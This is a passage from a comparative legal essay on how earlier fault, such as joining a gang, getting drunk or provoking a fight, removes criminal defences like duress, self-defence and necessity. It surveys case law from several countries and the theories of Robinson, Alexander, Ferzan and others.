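LeBel and Cromwell based their rule on what Canadian courts call moral involuntariness, the idea that the law should not punish someone who had no realistic choice. They reasoned that a person who knowingly runs the risk of coercion cannot later claim that he had no safe way out. This fails to separate the earlier act from the later one. A gang member who could have stayed out of the gang last year may still have no escape when someone threatens to shoot him today.

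*The Duress Mess* (2013), an editorial in the Criminal Law Quarterly signed K.R., attacks the rule on similar grounds. Canada's Criminal Code already denied its statutory defence to members of criminal associations, and the editorial objects to judges extending that restriction to the separate defence developed by the courts. On a harsh reading, a robber whose partners threaten to kill him must let them do so rather than commit arson. Canadian law does not deny the related defence of necessity merely because someone was breaking the law when the emergency arose. K.R. accepts that the requirement of actual knowledge should limit the damage.

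### Shared purpose in Australia

LeBel and Cromwell cited a scholar who said Australian law denies duress only to people who were actually aware of the risk. That is the rule in Australian common law. Section 10.2(3) of the federal Criminal Code, which CJAD's *Duress* reprints in full, instead removes the defence when the threat comes from someone the defendant chose to associate with in order to engage in "conduct of the kind actually carried out".

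A court applying this section considers why the defendant associated with the person who threatened him, and whether the crime was of the kind they had planned to commit together. It does not need to ask whether he foresaw any threats. The pickpocket joined his gang to pick pockets, so he can still plead duress to armed robbery unless a court decides that the two are the same kind of conduct. Baker and Ward, who dealt in cannabis and then robbed a superstore, would have a stronger case, because supplying drugs is clearly a different kind of conduct from robbery.

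*10.2 Duress*, a guide for practitioners from the Attorney-General's Department, treats the common law as apparently stricter than this rule. It usually is, but section 10.2(3) is sometimes stricter. Suppose a man joins friends to commit burglaries and has no reason to think they would ever hurt him. Before the third burglary he loses his nerve, and they threaten to kill him unless he goes in. A test based on what he foresaw would leave him with the defence, because he did not foresee the threat, but section 10.2(3) removes it.

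The section also helps people whose relationships have nothing to do with crime. The battered wife in Baroness Hale's example was not with her husband in order to shoplift, so knowing that he was violent would not deprive her of the defence. Brandford stayed with her boyfriend because of their relationship, so section 10.2(3) would not have removed her defence unless a court found that she had also joined him in order to supply drugs.

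### A reduced penalty in Germany

Germany is the only country in the table whose rule on self-induced duress itself provides for a reduced penalty. Section 35 of its Criminal Code excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to protect himself, a relative or someone close to him from a present danger to life, limb or liberty that cannot be averted in any other way. The danger does not have to come from a threat, so the section also covers emergencies that English lawyers would call duress of circumstances.

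In the English translation published by juris, a German legal information service, the excuse does not apply to the extent that the offender could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because he caused it. The text does not mention recklessness or negligence. Read literally, it could cover a man who caused the danger by accident. But the court must still decide whether he could be expected to accept it "under the circumstances", so it could treat an innocent mistake differently from joining a gang.

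A person who loses the excuse because he caused the danger can still receive a lower penalty under section 49(1). If the court reduces the penalty, a life sentence becomes a term of at least three years. For other prison sentences, the maximum falls by a quarter and any raised minimum also falls. A crime that normally carries between five and 15 years then carries between two years and 11 years and three months.

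English judges can also take threats into account when sentencing, as they did for Brandford. The advantage of the German provision is that it links the reduction directly to a failed excuse and allows a lower minimum sentence. But the defendant is still convicted, and the reduction is optional.

### India's robber gangs

India replaced its colonial criminal code in 2024 but kept the old rule on duress. LatestLaws' *BNS Section 32. Act to which a person is compelled by threats* has the same wording as section 94 of the 1860 code. The threat must make the defendant reasonably fear his own instant death, so a threat to kill his children is not enough. Duress is never an excuse for murder or for offences against the state that carry the death penalty.

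The defendant also loses the defence if he entered the situation voluntarily or because he feared some harm short of instant death. Vidhi Judicial's *Section 32 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) of 2023* prints two official explanations that apply this rule to dacoits, or gang robbers. A man who joins such a gang knowing its character cannot use the defence if his associates later force him to commit a crime. A smith can use it if the gang seizes him and forces him, under threat of instant death, to break open the door of a house.

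These examples are easy to follow because only one of the men chose to join the gang. The first explanation also covers someone who joined "by reason of a threat of being beaten", which is a harder case because hardly anyone would call that a free choice. Indian law treats him like a willing recruit on the view that he should have taken the beating, and he loses the defence even if the gang later threatens to kill him. The rule applies only if he knew what sort of people the dacoits were, but he need not have foreseen that they would coerce him.

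### Erdemović and the law of war crimes

An international court considered duress in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who admitted taking part in the shooting of unarmed Muslim men near Srebrenica in 1995. He said he would have been killed if he had refused. According to IWPR, which reported on the trials, the appeal judges ruled three to two that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier charged with war crimes or crimes against humanity that involve killing innocent people. Duress can still reduce the sentence.

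Judge Antonio Cassese was in the minority. In his dissent, published by the ICTY (1997), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, he drew four conditions for duress from earlier cases:

- The defendant acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
- He had no adequate way to avert it.
- His crime was not out of proportion to the threat.
- He had not voluntarily brought about the situation that led to the duress.

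Cassese thought the last condition mattered especially in war. He would deny duress to someone who freely and knowingly joined a unit or organisation that was "institutionally intent" on breaking humanitarian law. His rule is narrower than *Hasan*, because ordinary soldiers can foresee violence and coercion in almost any army. It would deny duress to a volunteer for a death squad, but not to a conscript in a regular army that later commits atrocities, because the conscript has not freely chosen a criminal organisation.

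He disagreed with the majority about killing. He thought a soldier might satisfy the requirement of proportion if others would certainly have killed the victims anyway, since his refusal would only have added his own death.

### Why Ongwen's plea of duress failed

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, does not explicitly include Cassese's last condition. Article 31(1)(d) requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he seeks to avoid. The threat can come from other people or from "other circumstances beyond that person's control".

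Those last words would exclude some emergencies a person created himself, but they do not clearly apply to threats from other people. The article therefore has no express rule denying duress to someone who chose to join a murderous militia. A prosecutor could argue that such a person did not act "necessarily and reasonably", but that phrase concerns his response to the threat, and he joined the militia before then.

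Dominic Ongwen's case might seem suited to settling the limits on self-induced duress. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted him when he was nine and forced him to take part in its crimes. He later rose to command a battalion and then a brigade. The International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity committed as an adult between 2002 and 2005, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

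Dominic Ongwen's lawyers pleaded duress at the International Criminal Court. According to the appeal summary in *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2022), the trial judges found that, when he committed his crimes, he was not under the kind of threat that article 31(1)(d) requires, either of imminent death or of serious bodily harm that was imminent or continuing. The appeal judges upheld that finding, so the defence failed before the court had to consider whether he had brought the threats on himself.

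The judges accepted that threatened harm might come later, but the threat itself had to be present and real when Ongwen acted, and a court had to assess it objectively. The evidence included his senior rank and his defiance of Kony. His lawyers argued that the judges had ignored the lasting effect of his childhood on his free will. The appeal judges replied that the charges concerned his conduct as an adult, and that it was reasonable to treat his childhood in the group as "not central to the issue". They said that earlier experiences which do not establish duress can still matter at sentencing.

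The Conversation's *Dominic Ongwen* criticises the court for deciding the plea on this one element of duress. *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) finds that the court has interpreted the defence inconsistently in Ongwen's case and a later one, and warns that reading it too strictly could make it meaningless.

If the judges had found a sufficient threat, they would have faced a harder version of the Indian examples. Like the smith, Ongwen was seized, but he stayed for years and became a commander. English law treats choosing to remain with criminals as prior fault, just as it does choosing to join them. A court would have had to decide when, if ever, Ongwen's staying became a choice.

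## Which other defences can earlier fault take away?

People can lose defences other than duress through their own earlier conduct. Such conduct can count against drunk defendants, diabetics who lose control of their actions, people who start fights and people who cause emergencies. Courts and legislatures have mostly written a separate rule for each case, and the rules do not fit together well.

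*Prior fault* (Child, 2014) sorts cases by the effect of the earlier fault. It can *block* a defence. Hasan had committed every element of aggravated burglary, including the intention, so without the defence of duress he was guilty. Earlier fault can also *construct* an offence. A man who is too drunk to know that he is hitting anyone lacks the state of mind that assault requires, so he does not need a defence. To convict him, a court has to substitute his earlier decision to get drunk for that missing state of mind.

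In *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*, Jahangir, Child and Crombag put the English rules on intoxication and loss of conscious control in the constructing group, and those on self-defence, duress and necessity in the blocking group. The difference affects how serious the earlier fault has to be. If getting drunk stands in for recklessness, it ought to be about as blameworthy as recklessness. A court that blocks a defence has no missing element of the offence to replace, so it needs some other reason to hold the earlier choice against the defendant.

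### Intoxication

The defendant in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Majewski* (1976) took drink and drugs and assaulted a pub landlord. He said he had not known what he was doing. The House of Lords held that this was no defence to a charge of assault, because he had chosen to become intoxicated.

The rule covers crimes of "basic intent", such as assault, manslaughter and criminal damage. For crimes of "specific intent", such as murder, a defendant can still argue that he was too drunk to form the intention. A man who kills while too drunk to intend serious harm is therefore likely to be convicted of manslaughter. He cannot use this argument if he got drunk to give himself the courage to kill.

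Lord Elwyn-Jones reasoned that taking drink or drugs to that extent is itself reckless, and that recklessness is enough for assault. But recklessness now means seeing a particular risk and taking it. Someone who starts drinking at six may foresee a hangover but not a fight at eleven. Goldberg, Child and colleagues argue in *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands* (2021) that the two kinds of fault are too different for one to replace the other.

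Lord Salmon admitted that strict logic could not justify the distinction between the two groups of crimes, and he relied on common sense and experience instead. The Lords' strongest reason was practical. If drunkenness were a general defence, a violent man would be more likely to be acquitted the more he drank.

The Court of Appeal loosened the theory in *Heard, R. v* (2007). Heard was drunk when he sexually assaulted a police officer who had taken him to hospital. The offence requires intentional touching, so his barrister argued that *Majewski*, which relied on recklessness, could not apply. The judges thought that Heard had plainly meant to touch the officer, drunk or not, but they answered the argument anyway. They said that getting drunk is only "broadly equivalent" in culpability to the missing state of mind. If it literally supplied that state of mind, a man could be guilty simply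 by getting drunk. They therefore extended the *Majewski* rule to an offence that nobody can commit recklessly, while accepting that a drunk person who stumbles into someone has still had an accident.

A defendant who misjudges the strength of a drink is still voluntarily intoxicated, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Intoxication*. Drugs such as LSD, which people know can cause unpredictable behaviour, count in the same way as alcohol. With a sedative such as Valium, the result depends on whether the defendant appreciated its likely effect on him.

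Kingston's case was different because he said that his co-defendant, Penn, had secretly drugged him, and that he would otherwise have controlled himself. Penn had drugged a boy as part of a plan to blackmail Kingston, and Kingston indecently assaulted the boy. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, records that the House of Lords unanimously refused to recognise a defence.

Lord Mustill held that the mental element of a crime concerns what the defendant intended, and that a person can have a criminal intention without being morally to blame for it. He also saw no good way to excuse an impulse that a drug released when the law does not excuse an equally strong impulse that comes entirely from within. Defendants could easily invent such a defence, and a judge could deal with a genuine case at sentencing.

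By his own account, Kingston had done nothing wrong before the drug took effect. This did not help him, because a lack of prior fault only preserves an excuse the law already recognises. Australia's federal code does recognise an excuse for involuntary intoxication. The Attorney-General's Department's *8.5 Involuntary intoxication* explains that people are not criminally responsible for conduct resulting from intoxication they did not bring on themselves.

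Under section 2.08 of the Model Penal Code, a defendant's choice to get drunk can both supply a missing element of an offence and block a defence. If the offence requires recklessness, a court ignores the fact that he was too drunk to notice a risk he would have noticed sober, a rule close to the one in *Majewski*. If the offence requires purpose or knowledge, he can use his drunkenness to show that he lacked it.

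The section also contains a true excuse, for people whose intoxication left them substantially unable to appreciate that their conduct was wrong or to control it. They lose this excuse if they knowingly took something they knew, or should have known, tends to intoxicate, unless they took it on medical advice or had some other legal excuse. Robinson objects that a man who kills in this state can then be guilty of murder, although he was at most negligent about causing death when he started drinking.

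### Loss of conscious control

Lawyers call an act without conscious control automatism. Like extreme drunkenness, it usually means an element of the offence is missing. The two leading English cases on prior fault both concern diabetics.

In *R v Quick* (1973), a nurse named Quick attacked a paraplegic patient and broke his nose. Quick said that his blood sugar had been too low. He had taken too much insulin, eaten very little and drunk alcohol. The trial judge ruled that this amounted to a plea of insanity, so Quick pleaded guilty and appealed. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the insulin, unlike the diabetes itself, was an external cause, so the jury should have considered automatism. But Lord Justice Lawton warned that a person could lose the defence if he should have foreseen his low blood sugar, for instance because he was skipping meals while on insulin.

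Ten years later, the judges in *R v Bailey* (1983) adopted a more generous test. Bailey had also taken insulin without eating properly. His trial judge told the jury that he could not rely on automatism he had brought on himself. Lord Justice Griffiths said this was wrong. Unless the cause was drink or drugs, the prosecution had to prove that the defendant was reckless, meaning he *knew* that what he did or failed to do was likely to make him aggressive, unpredictable or uncontrolled. The court still upheld Bailey's conviction because it thought the judge's mistake had not made the verdict unsafe.

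*Bailey* fits the idea of constructing an offence better than *Majewski* does. In *Bailey*, the jury has to decide what the defendant himself knew about the risk of missing a meal, because only actual awareness can replace the recklessness he lacked during the attack. Under *Majewski*, the court assumes that a drinker had this awareness. That assumption may be fair for most adults who drink alcohol, but it is harsh on someone whose reaction nobody could have predicted.

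The rule produces an odd result when a diabetic takes no insulin at all. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases* describes a defendant who had neither taken insulin nor eaten for several days. The court treated his high blood sugar as an internal cause, so the insanity rules applied, and English law has no prior-fault rule for insanity. Courts therefore don't formally ask whether a person who neglects his insulin for days was to blame, though they do ask this about someone who takes it and misses lunch. The person who neglects his insulin might still not go free, because a court can order treatment or supervision after a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. The Law Commission has still said that the difference seems out of step with the rest of the law.

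### Self-defence

The person who starts a fight cannot normally claim self-defence against someone who fights back. If Adam punches Ben and Ben hits back to protect himself, Ben is acting lawfully and Adam has no right to resist him. The usual term in American statutes for someone in Adam's position is "initial aggressor".

Adam can usually regain the defence if he stops fighting and makes this clear to Ben. If Adam backs away and says he has had enough, but Ben comes after him with a bottle, Adam can defend himself because Ben knows he no longer needs to use force. Adam has to communicate his withdrawal because Ben might otherwise reasonably think Adam was preparing to attack again.

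Many statutes are stricter with someone who provokes an attack as a pretext. Suppose Adam insults Ben so that Ben will swing at him and give him an excuse to break Ben's jaw. In Robinson's 1985 survey of these laws, every state with such a rule except Alaska denied Adam any way to regain the defence, even by withdrawing.

These statutes dealt badly with disproportionate responses. A passenger who shoves someone to get onto a bus is an aggressor. If the other person draws a gun, the passenger may have no time to withdraw and say so, yet many of the statutes, read literally, denied the passenger a defence for fighting back. Iowa avoided this by restoring the right to self-defence when the response was grossly disproportionate. Someone who provoked a fight as a pretext, but wanted only a fist fight, could also be convicted of murder for killing an opponent who pulled a knife.

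Courts could read the wording less strictly. In an Arizona case, a man argued with another player over a dice game in a clubroom, then left and came back. The quarrel resumed, and he killed the other player. The lower court thought that going back was enough provocation to take away his claim of self-defence. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, because only conduct "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict" could take that defence away.

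The leading English case is *Rashford* (2005), where a young man started a confrontation and then killed his opponent with a knife. The Court of Appeal held that the jury had to consider not just who started it, but whether the victim's violence was so out of proportion to the defendant's own conduct that he reasonably feared immediate danger and had no other way to escape.

Jahangir and colleagues point out that this leaves a difficult case open. A man may know that a particular rival will pull a knife over a few insults, and insult him anyway without wanting a fight. *Rashford* suggests that the man can defend himself, even though he foresaw the rival's response, because that response is disproportionate. If the rival had instead forced him to rob a shop, a court applying the reasoning in *Hasan* would refuse him the defence of duress.

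Drink can block self-defence as well. In England, a sober man who honestly but unreasonably thinks that someone is attacking him can still claim self-defence. A man whose mistake resulted from voluntary intoxication cannot, even on a charge of murder. Yet a drunk woman who broke a stranger's windows, thinking that the house belonged to a friend who would not have minded, had a defence to criminal damage. The court let her rely on her drunken belief because the statute protected an honest belief.

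### Necessity

Necessity applies when someone commits an offence to prevent a greater harm. English courts have rarely had to consider it, let alone the effect of prior fault, so the American rules are more useful here.

Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly brings about an emergency loses the defence for offences where recklessness is enough for guilt. If he was negligent, he loses it only for offences where negligence is enough.

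Suppose a hiker sees a storm warning, decides to risk it, and has to break into a cabin to survive, damaging the door and taking some food. Under the Code he could be guilty of damaging the door, because recklessness is enough for that offence, but not of stealing the food, because theft requires purpose. If he had instead carelessly failed to check the forecast, he would keep the defence to both charges.

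The Code is more lenient on necessity than on duress, where a reckless person loses the defence to every offence. It is hard to see why recklessly joining a gang should leave a man guilty of an intentional theft when recklessly walking into a storm does not. One possible reason is that someone who acts from necessity prevents a greater harm, so the public has some interest in letting him do it. Section 3.02(2) also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so it does not expressly deal with someone who creates an emergency on purpose.

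Other American statutes were much harsher. The Colorado law that Robinson cites allowed the defence only if the emergency arose "through no conduct of the actor". Read literally, this wording would deny the defence even to a hiker who had checked a seemingly reliable forecast and packed sensibly, because he would not have needed the cabin if he had stayed at home. A judge might read a requirement of fault into the statute, but Robinson thinks the need to do so confirms that the legislature drafted it badly.

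New York and several other states withheld the defence only from people who were at fault. This was fairer, but it left unclear what the person must be at fault *about*. The hiker might have been careless about the weather, or about the chance that bad weather would force him to break into someone's property. These laws also treated slight carelessness the same as a deliberate plan.

### England, Germany and the Netherlands

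In 1997, an Australian court acquitted Noa Nadruku, a rugby league player, of assaulting two women in Canberra, finding that he had been too drunk to form the necessary intent. Goldberg and colleagues consider how the three European systems would have dealt with him. All three would probably have convicted him, but for different reasons.

An English court would use his drinking to establish the offence. A Dutch court would hardly need to consider prior fault, because Dutch courts define intent so broadly that drunkenness almost never removes it. A German court would probably excuse the assault itself and convict him of the separate offence of getting dangerously intoxicated and then committing a wrongful act. That offence carries up to five years in prison, but never more than the maximum for the act he committed. If he had planned the assault before drinking, or could have foreseen it, a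 German court could convict him of assault under the doctrine of *actio libera in causa*.

The German offence describes more accurately what such a person did wrong. It still has a problem with luck, because two men can get equally drunk and only the one who happens to hit someone commits the offence. Goldberg and colleagues also advise caution about copying it, because German prosecutors seem reluctant to use it.

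The Dutch courts have moved towards blaming people for consequences they had little reason to expect. In 1981 they refused to excuse a man who killed his grandmother during a psychosis caused by cocaine and heroin. He had suffered bad effects before, and had injected a higher dose when he was already agitated. In 2008 they refused to excuse a man with a cannabis psychosis, though his lawyers said he had never had such symptoms before. It was enough that he could have known cannabis carries some risk.

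Goldberg and colleagues prefer the German approach, in which the person must have been able to foresee at least the type of crime. English judges imposed a similar requirement for duress in *Baker and Ward*, but Lord Bingham rejected it in *Hasan*. German courts also refuse to treat addiction itself as prior fault, because they do not want to punish someone for his character or way of life. Rakesh Lal, who said his dealers had got him addicted and then forced him to steal, could have used that argument.

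The comparison also found that courts in all three countries are reluctant to look for prior fault outside intoxication cases. German and Dutch courts can in theory blame a mentally ill person for not taking his medication, but they seldom do, partly because refusing treatment can be a symptom of the illness.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

Nearly all these rules deny a defence to someone who arranges an excuse in order to commit a crime. He chose the crime while he was still free to avoid it, whether he drank for courage or provoked a punch so that he could return it. Most of the rules also preserve a blameless person's defence, though the wording of Colorado's necessity statute did not.

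They conflict over everyone in between. Bailey could lose his defence only for a risk he knew about, Hasan could lose his for one he merely ought to have foreseen, and a drinker's actual foresight makes no difference.

Only the rules on self-defence give a person a clear way to undo his earlier fault. An aggressor who backs off and says so can regain the defence within seconds. Someone who leaves a gang has no settled way to do the same, and the gang may keep looking for him, as Hasan said Sullivan did.

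The distinction between blocking and constructing explains some of this. A man too drunk to intend serious harm can escape a murder conviction because he lacked that intention, whereas a coerced robber does intend to rob. But the distinction cannot explain why the blocking rules for self-defence, necessity and duress differ so much. English law blocks duress for carelessness, while after *Rashford* a man who starts a fight may still be able to claim self-defence.

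## Why should an earlier choice count against a later excuse?

Judges and legislators have never agreed on why an earlier choice should matter. Legal theorists have tried to explain why, often under the name *actio libera in causa*, Latin for an action that is free in its cause. Ferzan's *Provocateurs* gives the example of Albert, who wants to kill Betty but doubts his nerve, so he takes a hallucinogen that he knows will make him violent when he is alone with her. Albert had control over himself when he took the drug, even though he may have none when he kills her.

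Strictly, the term covers only people who create their own defence on purpose. Theorists use *actio illicita in causa* for people who know they may be creating one but do not intend to. Almost everyone would convict Albert of murder, but they disagree about why, and their reasons lead to very different results for a man who joins a gang without thinking about what the gang might make him do.

### Robinson's case for keeping the defence

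The camper whose defective muffler started a forest fire was at worst careless. Robinson also imagines a schemer who wants to burn his enemy's farm. The schemer lights a forest fire that threatens a town, so that someone will have to burn the farm as a firebreak, and then burns it himself. If any fault removes the defence, a careless camper and the schemer are both guilty of arson for burning the firebreak. Robinson thinks this is plainly wrong and traces the mistake to asking whether a person was at fault for the *situation*. His alternative has three premises.

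1. Whether an act is justified or excused depends on the circumstances when the person does it. Burning the farm saves the town whoever started the fire, and a man with a gun to his head is no less coerced because he once chose bad company.
2. Creating those circumstances was also an act, and the person usually had no defence when he did it.
3. How much he is to blame for that act depends on his state of mind at the time about the offence he would eventually commit.

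Robinson concludes that the law should allow the defence for the later act and convict the person, if at all, for the earlier one. The level of the offence would depend on what the person intended, foresaw or should have foreseen when creating the situation.

| State of mind when he starts the forest fire | Result for the farm if any fault removes the defence | Result for the farm under Robinson's proposal |
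|---|---|---|
| He wants the farm to burn as a firebreak | Guilty of arson | Guilty of arson, because he lit the forest fire for that purpose |
| He sees a risk that someone will have to burn it | Guilty of arson | Guilty of recklessly destroying property |
| He misses that risk but should have seen it | Guilty of arson | Guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence, if there is one |
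| He is not at fault | Keeps the defence | Not guilty |

He could also be guilty of burning the forest, but his level of fault may differ between the two offences. A man who lights a campfire in dry woods may know that it could spread but not imagine that it could threaten a town and force someone to burn a farm. He would then be reckless about the trees and at most negligent about the farm.

The proposal is harsher than existing law in some cases and more lenient in others. Robinson describes a man who knows that he beats his wife uncontrollably when drunk, and that the beatings get worse the more he drinks. He decides to kill her, drinks heavily for that purpose, and beats her to death while too drunk to know what he is doing. Under the Model Penal Code he would be guilty only of manslaughter, but Robinson would convict him of murder because he intended her death when he started drinking.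 If he had started drinking with no idea that he might hurt anyone, he would still be guilty of manslaughter under the Code, but Robinson would convict him of negligent homicide at most.

Robinson's rule would also cover people whom the law has been unable to punish. In a Kentucky case of 1879, a man said that a sleep disorder made him violent when anyone woke him. He had gone to sleep in the public room of a hotel carrying a deadly weapon, and he killed someone. The judges thought that he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but they knew of no law that allowed it if he was unconscious during the killing. Under Robinson's rule, he would be guilty of reckless homicide if he knew the danger when he fell asleep.

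Robinson says this only extends a principle courts already accept. Someone who tricks an innocent person into committing a crime is guilty of that crime, and in Robinson's cases the innocent person is the defendant's own later self. If a man pays a hypnotist to make somebody kill his wife, his guilt should not depend on whether the hypnotist uses a stranger or the man himself.

One objection is that the earlier act may be lawful. Robinson imagines a man who writes to a violent acquaintance, falsely claiming to have his stolen watch, so that the acquaintance will attack him and he can kill him in self-defence. Sending the letter may not be a crime. Robinson replies that a bad purpose often turns a lawful act into a crime. For example, anyone may make a new table look antique, but not in order to sell it as an antique.

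Robinson's rule has a more serious problem when applied to duress. Suppose a man joins a gang for the money, knowing that it sometimes forces members to rob shops, and it later forces him to rob one. Robinson would let him plead duress to the robbery. To convict him for joining, a prosecutor would have to show that he had the state of mind for robbery when he joined, which requires an intention to steal. He only foresaw a risk, and there is no offence of reckless robbery, so he might be guilty of nothing. Hasan would probably have gone free as well if the jury had believed him, since nothing suggests that he was planning a burglary when he got to know Sullivan. A legislature could fill the gap by making it an offence to expose oneself recklessly to coercion, with a lower penalty than for robbery.

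The practical reasons for keeping a schemer's defence are also weaker in duress cases. Robinson points out that if burning the firebreak were unlawful, the farmer could lawfully stop it and let the town burn. Two people could also set fire to the same field side by side, with only one of them justified. By contrast, nobody wants to encourage a coerced robbery, and the shopkeeper may resist it because duress is only an excuse, which leaves the argument from blame.

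### Robinson's own doubts

Robinson worried that juries could not apply his rule. They would have to decide what the defendant had been thinking earlier about an offence that had not yet happened, and perhaps whether he had a separate excuse at that time. Robinson cites a study in which jurors understood only 53.1% of their instructions individually and 63.3% when they worked together.

He answers that researchers mostly blame legal jargon, long-winded directions and judges who don't provide them in writing. His rule would take a judge one sentence to explain: the defendant is guilty if he had the required state of mind either when he committed the offence or when he created his defence. The Model Penal Code's rule on drunkenness, by contrast, needs a definition of "self-induced" intoxication and separate instructions about which states of mind intoxication can disprove.

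Robinson found the problem of proof harder to answer. Juries usually infer what someone intended from what he did. A man who climbs through a window with a knife probably meant to commit a burglary, but if he made friends with a drug dealer the previous summer, jurors can infer very little from that about whether he was thinking of burglary then. Robinson considered making the defendant prove that he had no such thought. He concluded that the US Supreme Court would probably not allow this, because prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. He ended the article by predicting that American law on the subject would remain "either unjust or unworkable".

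### Alexander: judge each act at its own time

Alexander agrees that the schemer should keep his defence for the later act, but sees no need for a special doctrine. In his view, a person's culpability depends on the risks he believes he is creating for others and his reasons for creating them. What the schemer does at the time of the offence (T2) cannot change what he believed when he created his defence (T1).

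Alexander's example for duress is Frank, who wants Frida dead but is afraid of being convicted. The Mob also wants to kill her, but she trusts Frank and would never let the Mob's members into her house. Frank visits the Mob's headquarters hoping that someone will threaten him with death unless he kills her. Someone does, and he kills her. Alexander would excuse the killing taken alone, but he would convict Frank of purposeful homicide for the visit that led to it, since Frank used the threat as a means of killing her.

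Alexander gives results less weight than Robinson does. He thinks an epileptic who knowingly drives without his medication has done wrong as soon as he sets off, whether or not he has a seizure. By the same reasoning, Frank would be just as culpable if Frida had been out when he called. Robinson would convict someone of the eventual offence only if it happened, although he would allow a conviction for attempt if the plan failed.

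Alexander's article deals mostly with schemers, who are easy to convict on almost any theory. His definition of culpability has a more striking result for people who are merely careless. A woman who never realises that her boyfriend might force her to carry drugs does not believe she is creating a risk, so by Alexander's definition she is not culpable at T1. If she is truly coerced at T2, she is not culpable then either, which puts Alexander's theory very far from *Hasan*.

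### Ferzan on people who forfeit a right

Ferzan accepts most of this for cases like the firebreak. She thinks it fails for people who provoke an attack on themselves, because provocation changes what the two sides may do to each other. Her main example, taken from an American judge, is a white supremacist who goes to the funeral of a black civil rights leader and shouts racial abuse at the mourners. When they rush at him, he pulls out a gun and kills several of them. On Alexander's approach, he could validly claim self-defence for the shooting, and any guilt would lie in the shouting. Ferzan finds it much more natural to say that he was not allowed to shoot.

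She argues that he knowingly created an unjustified risk that the mourners would attack him, and that a person cannot complain when a risk he created in this way comes about. He therefore forfeits the right to defend himself against their attack. The mourners still do wrong by attacking him, since insults do not justify violence.

She limits the forfeiture in three ways:

- The person must be aware of the risk. Someone who uses a racial slur with no idea what it means can still defend himself.
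- The risk must be unjustified. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman should she leave her house, she can go out and keep her right to self-defence.
- The person loses the right only against the kind of response he foresaw.

Alexander replies with an example based on the film *Death Wish*. Charles Bronson's character walks around at night looking like an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can shoot them. Suppose his gun jams, and an armed bystander knows about his plan. Alexander thinks the bystander may shoot the muggers, because they are more culpable than the man they are trying to kill. If the bystander may defend him, it is odd to say he may not defend himself.

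Ferzan answers that Bronson's character acts as a vigilante. He arranges a temptation that the muggers might never have faced, as police do when they entrap a suspect, and then punishes them for giving in. Private citizens are not entitled to do that where the state works reasonably well. This explains why his walks were wrong but does not fully answer Alexander's question about whose life the bystander should save.

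Ferzan's theory is difficult to extend to duress. The white supremacist loses a right against the people he provoked, whereas a coerced robber harms an uninvolved shopkeeper. A gang member may have less right to complain about the gang's threats, but that does not settle how much the law can expect him to suffer before he robs someone else. Ferzan herself says that necessity and intoxication do not change the rights between two people in the way that provocation does.

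Her three limits are still useful. *Hasan* has no equivalent of any of them, though the second is close to the "reasonable excuse" exception that Baroness Hale favoured.

### Finkelstein and Katz on the whole plan

Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz defend the opposite approach, in which the court judges the plan as a whole and then treats each part accordingly. In *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, Christopher (2011) sets out their argument in detail before criticising it.

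Finkelstein and Katz compare contrived defences with threats made to deter. A homeowner tells a would-be thief, "If you steal my property I will kill you." Killing someone over property is normally wrong, but the threat may prevent the theft without any violence, and it works only if the thief believes the owner will carry it out. They think that if the whole policy of threatening and following through does more good than harm, even the killing can be permissible. Conversely, someone who contrives a defence by arranging to be coerced loses the excuse he would normally have, because his act is part of a bad plan.

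They draw on the German theorist Joachim Hruschka, who argued that people have a secondary duty, alongside their ordinary duty to obey the law, not to create situations in which they would have to commit an offence that then looks justified or excused. His argument fits the common view that Frank is simply a murderer, and it doesn't require us to divide his conduct into a guilty visit and an excused killing.

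Christopher objects that one killing can belong to both kinds of plan. Suppose the homeowner makes his threat knowing that it will probably deter the thief, but hoping that it will provoke the thief into attacking him. The thief steals the property and attacks, and the owner kills him. The killing is permissible as the last step in a deterrent plan but not as the last step in a contrived defence. Finkelstein and Katz could answer that the owner's purpose should decide which plan he was following. Christopher responds with a version in which the owner makes the threat to deter the thief but knows that it will probably provoke an attack. He admits that such cases are unusual and that the comparison may hold for most others.

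The greater weakness for the voluntary association rule is that most people who lose the defence never had a plan. Baker and Ward dealt in cannabis to make money. If their story was true, the robbery was not part of that business, so the wrongness of the dealing cannot simply transfer to the robbery, as the wrongness of a plot would. Hruschka's secondary duty could perhaps cover people who create such situations carelessly, but we would then need to explain why a careless breach deserves a conviction for robbery.

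### Christopher's other criticisms

Christopher also tests Robinson's theory on self-defence. A uses a fake gun to make B believe he is about to kill her. B reaches for a real gun, and A, who has been waiting for this, draws a real one too. A bystander who knows everything can save only one of them. If A keeps his justification, as Robinson's rule seems to require, the bystander may not stop him and may only help him against the woman he tricked. Yet the law will convict A of murdering her. Christopher thinks the usual approach, which denies A the defence, gets this case right.

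Alexander's version can avoid the problem. He discusses a similar trick and concludes that the trickster is at best excused, because the person reaching for a gun is innocent. He also thinks bystanders should help whoever is less culpable, which here means B.

Christopher doubts one of Robinson's arguments for the firebreak, that a schemer with no defence will have less reason to save the town. The schemer already has an excellent reason, because he could otherwise face thousands of homicide charges. Christopher finds it more persuasive that the farmer should not be able to stop the schemer and that neighbours should be able to help him.

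His broadest criticism is that the whole doctrine may be arbitrary. Suppose one woman gives her enemy a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash, though she knows that only one flight in 500,000 does. Another tricks her enemy into attacking her so that she can kill in self-defence. Both enemies die. Although both women arranged a death in a way that was meant to avoid liability, the first has probably committed no offence, while the second loses her defence and is guilty of murder.

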